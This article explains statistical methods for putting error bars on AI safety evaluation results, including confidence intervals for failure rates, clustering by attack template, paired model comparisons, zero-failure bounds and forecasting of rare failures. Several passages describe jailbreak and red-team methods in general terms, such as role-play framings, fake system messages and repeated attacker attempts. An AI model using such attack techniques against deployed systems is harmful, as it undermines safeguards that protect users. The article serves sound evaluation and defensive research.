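# Estimating Uncertainty in AI Safety Evaluation Results Without Retraining the Model

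## What a safety score estimates and where its error comes from

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something its developer or a regulator doesn't want it to do. To test a language model, evaluators usually collect its responses to a set of prompts, and a judge, either a person or another model, labels each response as a failure or not. In red teaming, the prompts are deliberate attacks, such as requests for harmful instructions presented as part of a story. The share of responses labeled as failures is the model's failure rate on that test, and like any figure computed from a sample, it has some error. Part of the error comes from the test, and part comes from training, because a second model trained the same way would have scored somewhat differently. The standard way to measure the error from training is to retrain the model many times, but this is too expensive for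 a large model, so statisticians use approximations that need only the one model they have.

Suppose a red team sends 400 attack prompts to a model, once each, and the judge marks 24 responses as failures, a failure rate of 6%. The figure needs no error bar if it only describes that session. But people who commission red teams want to know about responses the model has not given yet, so they treat the 6% as an estimate and need to specify what quantity it estimates.

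What a safety score estimates depends on details that are easy to overlook. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the developer Z.ai, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported how often attackers could hijack AI agents, with error bars of one standard error. The evaluators tried 31 public attacks, picked the best ones for each model on separate development data, and scored only those. Their percentage estimates a model's vulnerability to an attacker who tries many attacks and uses the ones that work best against that model. An average over all 31 attacks would estimate a different quantity, presumably a lower one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should define the quantity first, by stating which population of harmful requests it covers, what counts as success, and under what conditions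 the attacker works.

### One checkpoint or the whole recipe

A checkpoint is one trained model with fixed weights. A training recipe is the data, architecture, settings and procedure used to produce a checkpoint, with the random seed free to vary, so running it twice produces two different checkpoints. The 6% could estimate this checkpoint's failure rate over the whole population of prompts that the 400 represent, or the average failure rate of all the checkpoints the recipe might have produced.

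In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) write the two targets as L(s), the expected score of the model trained with seed s, and θ, the average of L(s) over all seeds. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early and much-studied language model, because many published claims about its design rested on a few released checkpoints.

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) uses two products to illustrate the difference between evaluating a trained model and evaluating the method used to train it. A company that builds an instrument for classifying blood cells puts one finished classifier into the instrument, so it needs to know that classifier's accuracy. A company that sells a mail program that learns each user's idea of junk has to choose a learning algorithm, because every customer will end up with a different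 filter. The same difference applies to safety decisions. A lab deciding whether to release a set of weights needs the failure rate of those weights, regardless of how a sibling checkpoint would have behaved. A researcher who claims that a new safety training method halves the rate of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) is making a claim about the method, because other people will use it in their own training runs.

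In practice, evaluators measure one checkpoint but draw conclusions about the training recipe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers treat jailbreak benchmark results from a single checkpoint as a property of the pretraining data and safety training. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face and found three that gave results from more than one training run. They are mainly concerned with services that rerun one recipe on each customer's data. Such a service needs to check each model before shipping it, and also needs a figure for the recipe to decide whether to keep using it. For that decision, they distrust even the average over runs, because a good average can hide a few runs that collapsed.

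A similar choice arises over the prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The interval is wider for the universe because it allows for the possibility that different questions were chosen, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the universe. For the red team's 400 prompts, the universe is nearly always the relevant target. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, but prompts that a few people wrote by hand over a fortnight are not obviously a random sample of any population.

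### Five sources of error

Between the recipe and the reported 6%, chance enters at five points. In the order in which an evaluator meets them:

1. The prompts are a finite sample. Another 400 from the same population would include some easier attacks and some harder ones.
2. The responses are samples too. A model that picks its words at random may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. Miller splits the score on each prompt into the prompt's own average and a random remainder, and the variances of the two parts add. Asking the same prompt several times shrinks only the remainder.
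3. The judge makes mistakes. Human raters disagree with each other, and a model used as a judge can change its label when asked again.
4. The training data is one sample from its source. Another crawl of the web, or another batch of preference labels from the same pool of workers, would have produced a slightly different model.
5. The training seed sets the initial weights, the order of the examples and any other random step in training. Even a fixed seed does not pin the result down completely, since, as Choi and colleagues note, the same seed can yield a different model on other hardware or library versions.

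Prompts, responses and labels together make up the evaluation noise, which would remain even if the checkpoint never changed. The other two sources are training-data uncertainty and seed variance. Dietterich (1998) gives almost the same list: test data, training data, the algorithm's internal randomness and mislabelled test examples. It leaves out only the sampled responses, because his classifiers gave the same answer every time. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) adds the search for good settings, such as the learning rate. That search is a source of error only for someone who means to repeat it, so it adds none when the recipe specifies the settings.

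### Variance within and between checkpoints

The law of total variance ties these sources together. Write R for the reported failure rate and C for the checkpoint, and imagine repeating everything, training included. Then

Var(R) = E( Var(R | C) ) + Var( E(R | C) ).

In words, the total variance of the reported rate equals the average evaluation noise of a single checkpoint plus the variance between checkpoints in their own expected rates. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, use this split for neural networks that predict a quantity with an error margin, and the same algebra holds for a failure rate. The between-checkpoint term splits once more. With D for the training data and p(C) for the expected rate of checkpoint C,

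Var( p(C) ) = E( Var(p(C) | D) ) + Var( E(p(C) | D) ),

which is seed variance, averaged over possible data sets, plus training-data uncertainty. If the claim concerns a recipe with exactly this data, the training-data part drops out and only the seed matters.

Testing one checkpoint, however thoroughly, does not directly measure the between-checkpoint term. How this affects an error bar depends on what one imagines repeating, because standard error, confidence intervals and coverage are all defined over repetitions. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repetitions of the procedure that produced it. A confidence interval is a range that the analyst computes from the data by a rule meant to capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, commonly 95%. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the range actually captures the true value.

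In the red-team example, 24 failures in 400 prompts give a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for the fixed checkpoint, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 3.7% to 8.3%. Suppose, for illustration, that failure rates vary across checkpoints from this recipe with a standard deviation of 2 points. As an estimate of the recipe's average, the reported rate then has a standard error of √(1.2² + 2²), or about 2.3 points. The original interval, which is also plus or minus 2.3 points, therefore covers the recipe's average in roughly 68% of repetitions instead of 95%. If the red team raises the number of prompts to 40,000, the interval shrinks to plus or minus 0.23 points, and its coverage of the recipe's average falls to about 9%. The extra prompts make the estimate for the checkpoint much more precise, but they also make the interval more misleading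 when it is read as a statement about the recipe.

### The price of repeating the training

When no formula is available, the standard way to estimate a standard error is the bootstrap. The analyst draws n records at random with replacement from the original n, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputes the score and repeats this many times. The spread of the recomputed scores approximates the standard error. The 400 evaluation labels already exist, and a laptop can process a thousand resamples in moments. Miller thinks the bootstrap is unnecessary for a plain average over many independent questions, where a formula gives the same answer.

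In principle, the bootstrap also works for training data. The analyst resamples the training examples, trains a new model on them, tests it, and repeats, so each resample requires a full training run. Bouthillier and colleagues did this on five tasks with small models, using 200 runs for each source of variation they examined. Resampling the data changed the scores more than any other source within training. This result may overstate training-data uncertainty, because they tested each model on the examples its resample had left out, so the test set changed along with the training set. On their three classification tasks, a simple model of test-set noise matched the spread in scores well.

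Those experiments took about eight GPU-years, or some 70,000 GPU-hours. Language models need far more computing time. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, identical except for the seed that set the initial weights. According to their appendix, each run used 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps at 4.3 seconds a step, which comes to just under 60 hours, or about 15,300 GPU-hours. The ten runs together took about 153,000 GPU-hours. Fewer than five of them would match the computing time of the entire earlier study. Testing a checkpoint on all 13 of their benchmarks took 8 GPUs three and a half hours, or 28 GPU-hours, so each additional training run took as much computing time as about 550 additional evaluations. The ten runs show only the variation due to the seed, since all of them used the same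 data. A bootstrap over the training data with 200 resamples would need about 3 million GPU-hours at this size, and a 7-billion-parameter model is small by the standards of 2026.

Some versions need less computing, but each has a drawback. Choi and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, which let them do 2,124 runs on models of up to 14 billion parameters. This leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, so it misses any variation from pretraining. Sellam and colleagues devised a bootstrap that resamples finished checkpoints and test examples together. It takes little computing once the checkpoints exist, but each of the 25 copies of BERT took four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

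### Errors that no interval covers

Everything so far concerns random error, which would average out over enough repetitions. Chouldechova and colleagues are mostly worried about systematic error, where the test measures the wrong thing every time. They examined a large jailbreak study whose 160 "harmful" prompts were meant to break the usage policies of the big AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. The study had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding more prompts of the same sort would make that figure more precise, but it wouldn't make it a better measure of safety.

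A biased judge does similar damage, and here the arithmetic is short. Let α be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is right on 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates still come out at 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge errs in different directions. (The figures fit a judge that catches 90% of failures and flags 30% of harmless responses on one system, against 76% and 16% on the other.)

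The judge's errors distort the score more when failure rates are low, as safety evaluators hope they will be. If a model fails on 1% of prompts and the judge catches 90% of failures but flags 5% of harmless responses, the expected measured rate is about 5.9%, mostly from false alarms. With 40,000 prompts, the 95% interval would run from roughly 5.6% to 6.1%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. Evaluators who have measured the judge's two error rates against careful human labels can correct for them, though the correction adds some uncertainty. Without those labels, even retraining the model a hundred times would not fix the error, because the same judge would score every checkpoint.

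Comparisons between safety scores can be wrong even when the prompts and the judge are perfect. In one published comparison, one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The two percentages therefore estimate different quantities, and adding error bars would not make them comparable.

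## Wald intervals for the failure rate of one checkpoint

With the checkpoint fixed, only evaluation noise is left. Evaluators usually report it with the Wald interval, which is the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 24 failures in 400 prompts, the interval is 3.7% to 8.3%. The method works well in large tests with plenty of failures, but badly in the many safety tests that find only a handful.

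### From the central limit theorem to an interval

Suppose a red team draws n prompts independently from some population and sends each one once, and suppose the judge's labels are correct. If the true failure rate is p, a single label (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The observed rate p̂ is the average of n such labels, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). The central limit theorem supplies the shape of its distribution. As n grows, the distribution of

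(p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

approaches the standard normal, which puts 95% of its probability between −1.96 and 1.96. The evaluator doesn't know p, so p̂ takes its place under the root, a substitution that does no harm in the limit of large n. Rearranging gives the 95% Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 6 failures in 200 prompts, the observed rate is 3%, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%.

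The Wald interval is unreliable mostly because it uses the estimated failure rate in place of the true rate when calculating the standard error. A test that finds few failures by chance therefore gives both a low estimate and a small standard error. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 200 prompts has a 13% chance of finding no failures, in which case the interval contains only zero. Over many repetitions of this test, the interval covers the true rate 86.5% of the time instead of 95%, and nearly all the misses make the model look safer than it is. The interval can also include impossible negative rates, as it does in any test of 14 or more prompts with one, two or three failures.

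### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the substitution. For each candidate rate p, the evaluator works out the standard error that p itself would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the limits, with z = 1.96:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

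For 6 failures in 200, the Wilson interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. If the true rate were 6.4%, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and the observed 3% would be 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. The interval's midpoint is 3.9% rather than 3%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the midpoint as the failure rate after adding about four imaginary observations, half of them failures.

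The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of six or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of six or more is 2.5%. Here the interval is 1.1% to 6.4%.

A Bayesian evaluator can instead treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first and then update on the data. After k failures in n prompts, the updated belief about the rate is a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. The Beta-posterior interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution, which here is 1.4% to 6.4%.

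| Method | 6 failures in 200 | 0 failures in 200 | Coverage at a true rate of 1%, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.6% to 5.4% | 0% to 0% | 86.5% |
| Wilson | 1.4% to 6.4% | 0% to 1.9% | 94.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.1% to 6.4% | 0% to 1.8% | 98.4% |
| Beta posterior | 1.4% to 6.4% | 0.01% to 1.8% | 94.8% |

Only the Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate and sample size, as long as the prompts are independent. However, it is usually wider than necessary.

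The Wilson interval is a good approximation. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for AI agents that operate a computer, which may get only a few attempts at each task, and describes its coverage as near nominal with as few as three attempts. Coverage does drop at some true rates. With 200 prompts and a true rate just under 0.09%, the interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time, because a single failure puts the lower limit above the true rate and the interval then overstates how often the model fails.

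The Beta interval has a different guarantee. If the uniform starting belief is right, the interval contains the true rate with 95% probability. Its coverage is therefore 95% on average over all rates from 0 to 1, but can be much lower at particular rates. With 200 prompts, its lower limit is never below about 0.01%, so it always misses true rates smaller than that. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can avoid this by reporting the 95th percentile alone.

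### How large a test the central limit theorem needs

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 artificial datasets from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse for smaller datasets. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their nominal level at every size. On real data from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, some models' Wald intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

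The simulation slightly favors the Beta interval because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally no worse than that of the Wald intervals. The 92.5% figure probably overstates the Wald interval's coverage in safety work, because it averages over accuracies spread evenly across the whole range, while failure rates are near zero. At a true failure rate of 1% and 100 prompts, 37% of tests produce no failures, and the Wald interval's coverage is about 63%.

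Miller recommends the central limit theorem for any evaluation with many questions and scores of finite variance. A single formula then handles both fractional and pass-or-fail scores, and it extends to grouped questions and differences between models. His examples include benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues do not object to using the theorem at that size. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and perform no worse in large samples, so there is little reason to risk using the theorem on a sample that may be too small. They deliberately avoid giving a minimum sample size.

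When failures are rare, the Wald interval's coverage depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures, n × p, rather than on the number of prompts alone. A test with 10,000 prompts and a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has one expected failure, as does a test with 100 prompts and a rate of 1%, and coverage is 63% in both cases. With 600 failures in 10,000 prompts, the Wald and Wilson limits differ by only about 0.02 percentage points, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Miller's advice is therefore sound for a benchmark that a model fails 6% of the time, but risky for one of the same size that it almost never fails.

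Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable for small tests. If the data contain no failures, neither does any resample, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the Wald interval. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per dataset and still found poor coverage. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests of fewer than 100 items, based on separate simulations.

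### Attack templates and shared requests

Every interval so far assumes independent prompts, but red teams rarely write them that way. They take a few attack templates, such as a role-play framing or a fake system message, and fill each with many harmful requests. A model that is weak against one template tends to fail on many of the prompts built from it.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. Write s(i, c) for the score of prompt i in cluster c and s̄ for the overall average. The clustered variance, in the form Miller gives it, is

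SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s(i, c) − s̄)(s(j, c) − s̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different prompts in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the added term is near zero. If they always agree, each cluster counts as one observation.

Suppose the 200 prompts came from 20 templates with 10 requests each, and all 6 failures came from one template. The clustered standard error is then 2.9 points instead of 1.2. The increase is reasonable because one weak template in 20 is little evidence of how common such templates are. The resulting 95% interval runs from −2.7% to 8.7%, so the clustered formula has the same problem with small counts as the simple one. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, neither formula reached its nominal coverage in small samples, but a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each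 cluster did.

The size of the correction varies widely across real benchmarks. Using Anthropic models, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.10 times the simple ones on RACE-H, a reading test. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

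A more accurate interval for a single proportion does not solve this problem. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for models playing games, where many trials share a prompt and a history. Resampling whole groups of trials widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. The safety benchmark *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures illegal behaviour by AI agents, expands 60 original requests into 600 variants and clusters its standard errors by original request.

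When a test puts every request through every template, its results have two overlapping groupings, by template and by request, since some requests are harder to refuse than others whatever the template. The usual remedy is to compute the clustered variance once by template and once by request, add the two, and subtract the simple variance, which the sum includes twice. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a regression approach that estimates each item's difficulty and splits the variance into its sources. This gives evaluators more information, but Arawjo points out that such models are hard to fit to small samples.

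### Several responses to each prompt

Asking the model the same question K times creates clusters as well. Miller's treatment is to average the K scores for each prompt first and compute the standard error from the n averages. Treating all n × K responses as independent would give a standard error that is too small. With x for a prompt's own failure probability and σ² for the variance of a single response around it, the variance of the overall rate is

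( Var(x) + E(σ²)/K ) / n.

If failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, sampling two responses per prompt instead of one cuts the variance of the estimated failure rate by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. How much repetition helps a safety test depends on how failures are distributed across prompts. When the overall failure rate is 3%, a repeated response reduces the variance as much as a new prompt if every prompt has a 3% chance of causing a failure, but it doesn't help if 3% of the prompts always cause failures and the rest never do. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can even raise the variance between prompts.

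Evaluators also need to state whether they are counting prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Claude 2's model card, where Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card omits the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

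### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A safety team often wants to know whether a new model fails less than the old one. If each model has its own set of prompts, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. If both face the same prompts, the evaluator can take the difference on each prompt and treat those differences as the data. The variance is then

( Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B) ) / n,

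which is smaller whenever the two models tend to fail on the same prompts.

Suppose the old model fails on 24 of 400 prompts and the new one fails on 15, including 13 that the old model also fails. The failure rate falls by 2.25 percentage points. Treating the two rates as independent gives an interval of −0.7 to 5.2 points for the improvement, so the new model could be worse. The paired interval is 0.5 to 4.0 points. All the evidence for a difference comes from the 13 other prompts, on which only one model fails. The old model fails on 11 of these and the new model on 2. Because there are so few, an exact calculation is a sensible check. If either model were equally likely to be the one that fails on each of these prompts, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time.

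Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard paired interval, like the others, contains the true value too rarely in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian version. Arawjo reports that the Bayesian version gets worse beyond about 125 items, so neither is a safe default at every sample size. Pairing also requires giving both models identical prompts. If the red team tunes its attacks to each model, it can at most pair the underlying requests.

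Detecting an improvement takes more prompts than many safety benchmarks have. For a difference δ, Miller's formula for the number of independent prompts is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²,

where ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the models' own failure probabilities, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average response variances. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. In his example, spotting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions. Differences between rare failure rates are much smaller than that. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model without pairing, even with a one-sided test. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect it only 23% of the time.

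### When the test finds no failures

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after a clean test:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 200 prompts, the bound is 1.49%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The Clopper-Pearson limit of 1.8% in the table is higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

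An evaluator can use the same formula to choose the size of a test. If a model fails 1% of the time, a red team needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. It needs about 3,000 prompts if the failure rate is 0.1%, and about 30,000 if the rate is 0.01%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through a 520-prompt test without a failure 59% of the time.

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should move someone's beliefs. Compare the hypothesis that the failure rate is p with the hypothesis that it is half that. The clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

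[ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]ⁿ,

which is roughly e^(−np/2). At a rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts cut the odds in half and 458 cut them to a tenth. With a budget of 100,000 trials, the odds can fall by half only if p is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that, no affordable clean result meets even this weak standard, and Kaur argues that developers should look for evidence other than benchmarks. The exact boundary depends on the comparison. Replacing the half rate with a rate of zero would lower it to about 0.7 in 100,000, which hardly changes the conclusion.

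All these figures assume that trials are approximately independent. Evaluators can't check this when there are no failures, because they can't see whether failures cluster, so they have to take a correlation from elsewhere. If clusters contain m prompts with correlation ρ between their results, a common approximation divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 299 prompts are equivalent to about 157 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and prefers to model the clustering itself. By this reckoning, a hundred prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply count as one trial.

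Better attacks can provide more evidence than extra prompts. If a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. Evaluators need to know both percentages to use this argument, because a failed campaign would carry no information if the campaign also broke acceptable models 90% of the time. They have to get the 90% figure by trying the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never publish such figures.

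### Forecasting failures rarer than any in the test

A deployed model may answer billions of prompts, far more than any test contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test prompt by estimating the probability that it draws a harmful response (the elicitation probability), even when the sampled response was harmless. They can compute this directly for one specific harmful text, using the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, but they have to sample the same prompt hundreds of times to estimate it for harmful responses in general.

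The Gumbel-tail forecast converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). If the distribution of scores has the right kind of tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to prompts too rare to have appeared. It is named after the Gumbel distribution, one of three that describe the extremes of large samples.

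Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, but the worst prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, and the tenth worst has a 1 in a million chance. If p is the chance of failure, −log p is 9.2 for the worst prompt and 13.8 for the tenth worst, a ratio of 1.5. If −log p keeps shrinking by that factor each time prompts become ten times rarer, the worst prompt in 100,000 will cause a failure about 1.7% of the time.

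Jones and colleagues tested the method on machine-written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

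The forecast relies on two assumptions that the test data can't confirm. The deployment prompts must come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the ten highest scores must be far enough into the tail for the straight line to continue. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) works out what happens when the second assumption fails. Random variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. If the tail is heavier than the line implies, the forecast is too low. It can be far too low when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test happened to miss, because the line then describes only the other kinds.

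In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. They designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real user prompts marked as toxic. For those prompts, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had generated all the prompts for each substance from one instruction, so their tests were probably less likely than a sample of real traffic to miss an entire kind of prompt.

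To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until its worst failures fall on the line. This cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. But fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint that is easier to forecast, so it doesn't help an evaluator who has to report on the existing weights.

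## The delta method for scores computed from several estimates

Many figures in a safety report, such as how much a filter helps or how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed eventually, are computed from one or more failure rates. The Wald formula gives a standard error for each rate, but not for a figure computed from those rates. The delta method approximates that standard error by treating the computation as linear near the estimates. The checkpoint stays fixed, so the intervals cover only evaluation noise.

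### From a tangent line to a standard error

Let p̂ be an estimated failure rate, p the true rate, and g(p) the metric of interest. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve g with its tangent at p:

g(p̂) ≈ g(p) + g′(p)(p̂ − p).

Only p̂ is random on the right-hand side, so

Var( g(p̂) ) ≈ g′(p)² × Var(p̂).

If the metric rises by three points for every point of p̂, its standard error is three times that of p̂. As the sample grows, p̂ tends to be closer to p, where the tangent approximates g better, so g(p̂) approaches a normal distribution whenever p̂ does. The evaluator then evaluates the derivative at p̂ to estimate the standard error, and takes g(p̂) plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (Zepeda-Tello, Schomaker and colleagues, 2022) gives the full argument with code, though its first one-dimensional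 formula prints g′ where it should have g′².

With several estimates θ̂₁, θ̂₂ and so on, the tangent line becomes a tangent plane. Its slopes form the gradient ∇g, the list of partial derivatives of g. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimates, then

Var( g(θ̂) ) ≈ ∇gᵀ Σ ∇g.

For two estimates with slopes g₁ and g₂, this is

g₁² Var(θ̂₁) + g₂² Var(θ̂₂) + 2 g₁g₂ Cov(θ̂₁, θ̂₂).

The covariance is easy to forget, and it is rarely zero in practice, because evaluators usually compute all their estimates from the same prompts.

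### Failure rates before and after a mitigation

Suppose a model fails on 24 of 400 prompts. The developer adds an input filter, and the model now fails on 15 of the same 400, including 13 that it failed before. (These are the counts from the earlier comparison of two models.) The ratio of the new failure rate to the old one is 0.625.

A ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise far above one, so its sampling distribution is lopsided. Its logarithm, log p̂₂ − log p̂₁, is usually closer to normal. The slopes are −1/p₁ and 1/p₂, which gives

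Var(log ratio) ≈ (1 − p₁)/(n p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n p₂) − 2 Cov(p̂₁, p̂₂)/(p₁p₂).

The covariance is the share of prompts that fail both times, minus p₁p₂, all divided by n. The first two terms add up to 0.103 and the covariance term subtracts 0.067, which leaves a variance of 0.036 and a standard error of 0.19. The 95% interval for the log ratio runs from −0.84 to −0.10. Exponentiating gives 0.43 to 0.91 for the ratio, so the filter removes between 9% and 57% of failures.

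Ignoring the covariance would give an interval of 0.33 to 1.17, and the evaluator could not rule out that the filter does harm. Including the covariance but skipping the logarithm would give 0.39 to 0.86, which is somewhat too favorable to the filter at both ends.

### The risk from repeated attempts

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

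g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, with slope g′(p) = k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For 6 failures in 200 prompts and k = 50, the estimated risk is 78%. The slope there is 11.2, so a standard error of 1.2 points for p̂ becomes 13.6 points for the risk, and the delta interval runs from 52% to 105%.

The upper limit is impossible because the tangent keeps rising as the true curve flattens near 100%. The sample is also small for a normal approximation. Zepeda-Tello and colleagues ask for np(1 − p) of at least 9, and here it is 5.8.

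When a metric depends on a single rate, an easy remedy is to apply g to the limits of that rate's confidence interval. The Wilson interval for p runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, which gives an interval of about 50% to 96% for the risk. Because g always rises with p, this interval contains the true risk exactly when the Wilson interval contains p, so the two intervals have the same coverage however curved g is.

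A confidence interval does not correct for a wrong formula, and 1 − (1 − p)^k is often wrong. It holds if every attempt uses a fresh prompt drawn at random, but not if the attacker sends the same prompt 50 times and prompts differ in how often they work. If x is the probability that a given prompt works, the risk for a random prompt is the average of 1 − (1 − x)^k over prompts, which is never higher than the formula's answer and can be far lower. For example, if 3% of prompts always work and the rest never do, 50 attempts succeed 3% of the time, the same as one attempt. If x instead follows a beta distribution with mean 3% and standard deviation 5 percentage points, 50 attempts succeed 44% of the time, compared with the formula's 78%.

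Real prompts differ at least this much. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared the odd-numbered responses with the even-numbered ones. The agreement between the two halves implies that, in the first twelve models they trained, about 94% of the variance in measured failure rates between prompts came from real differences rather than random sampling variation.

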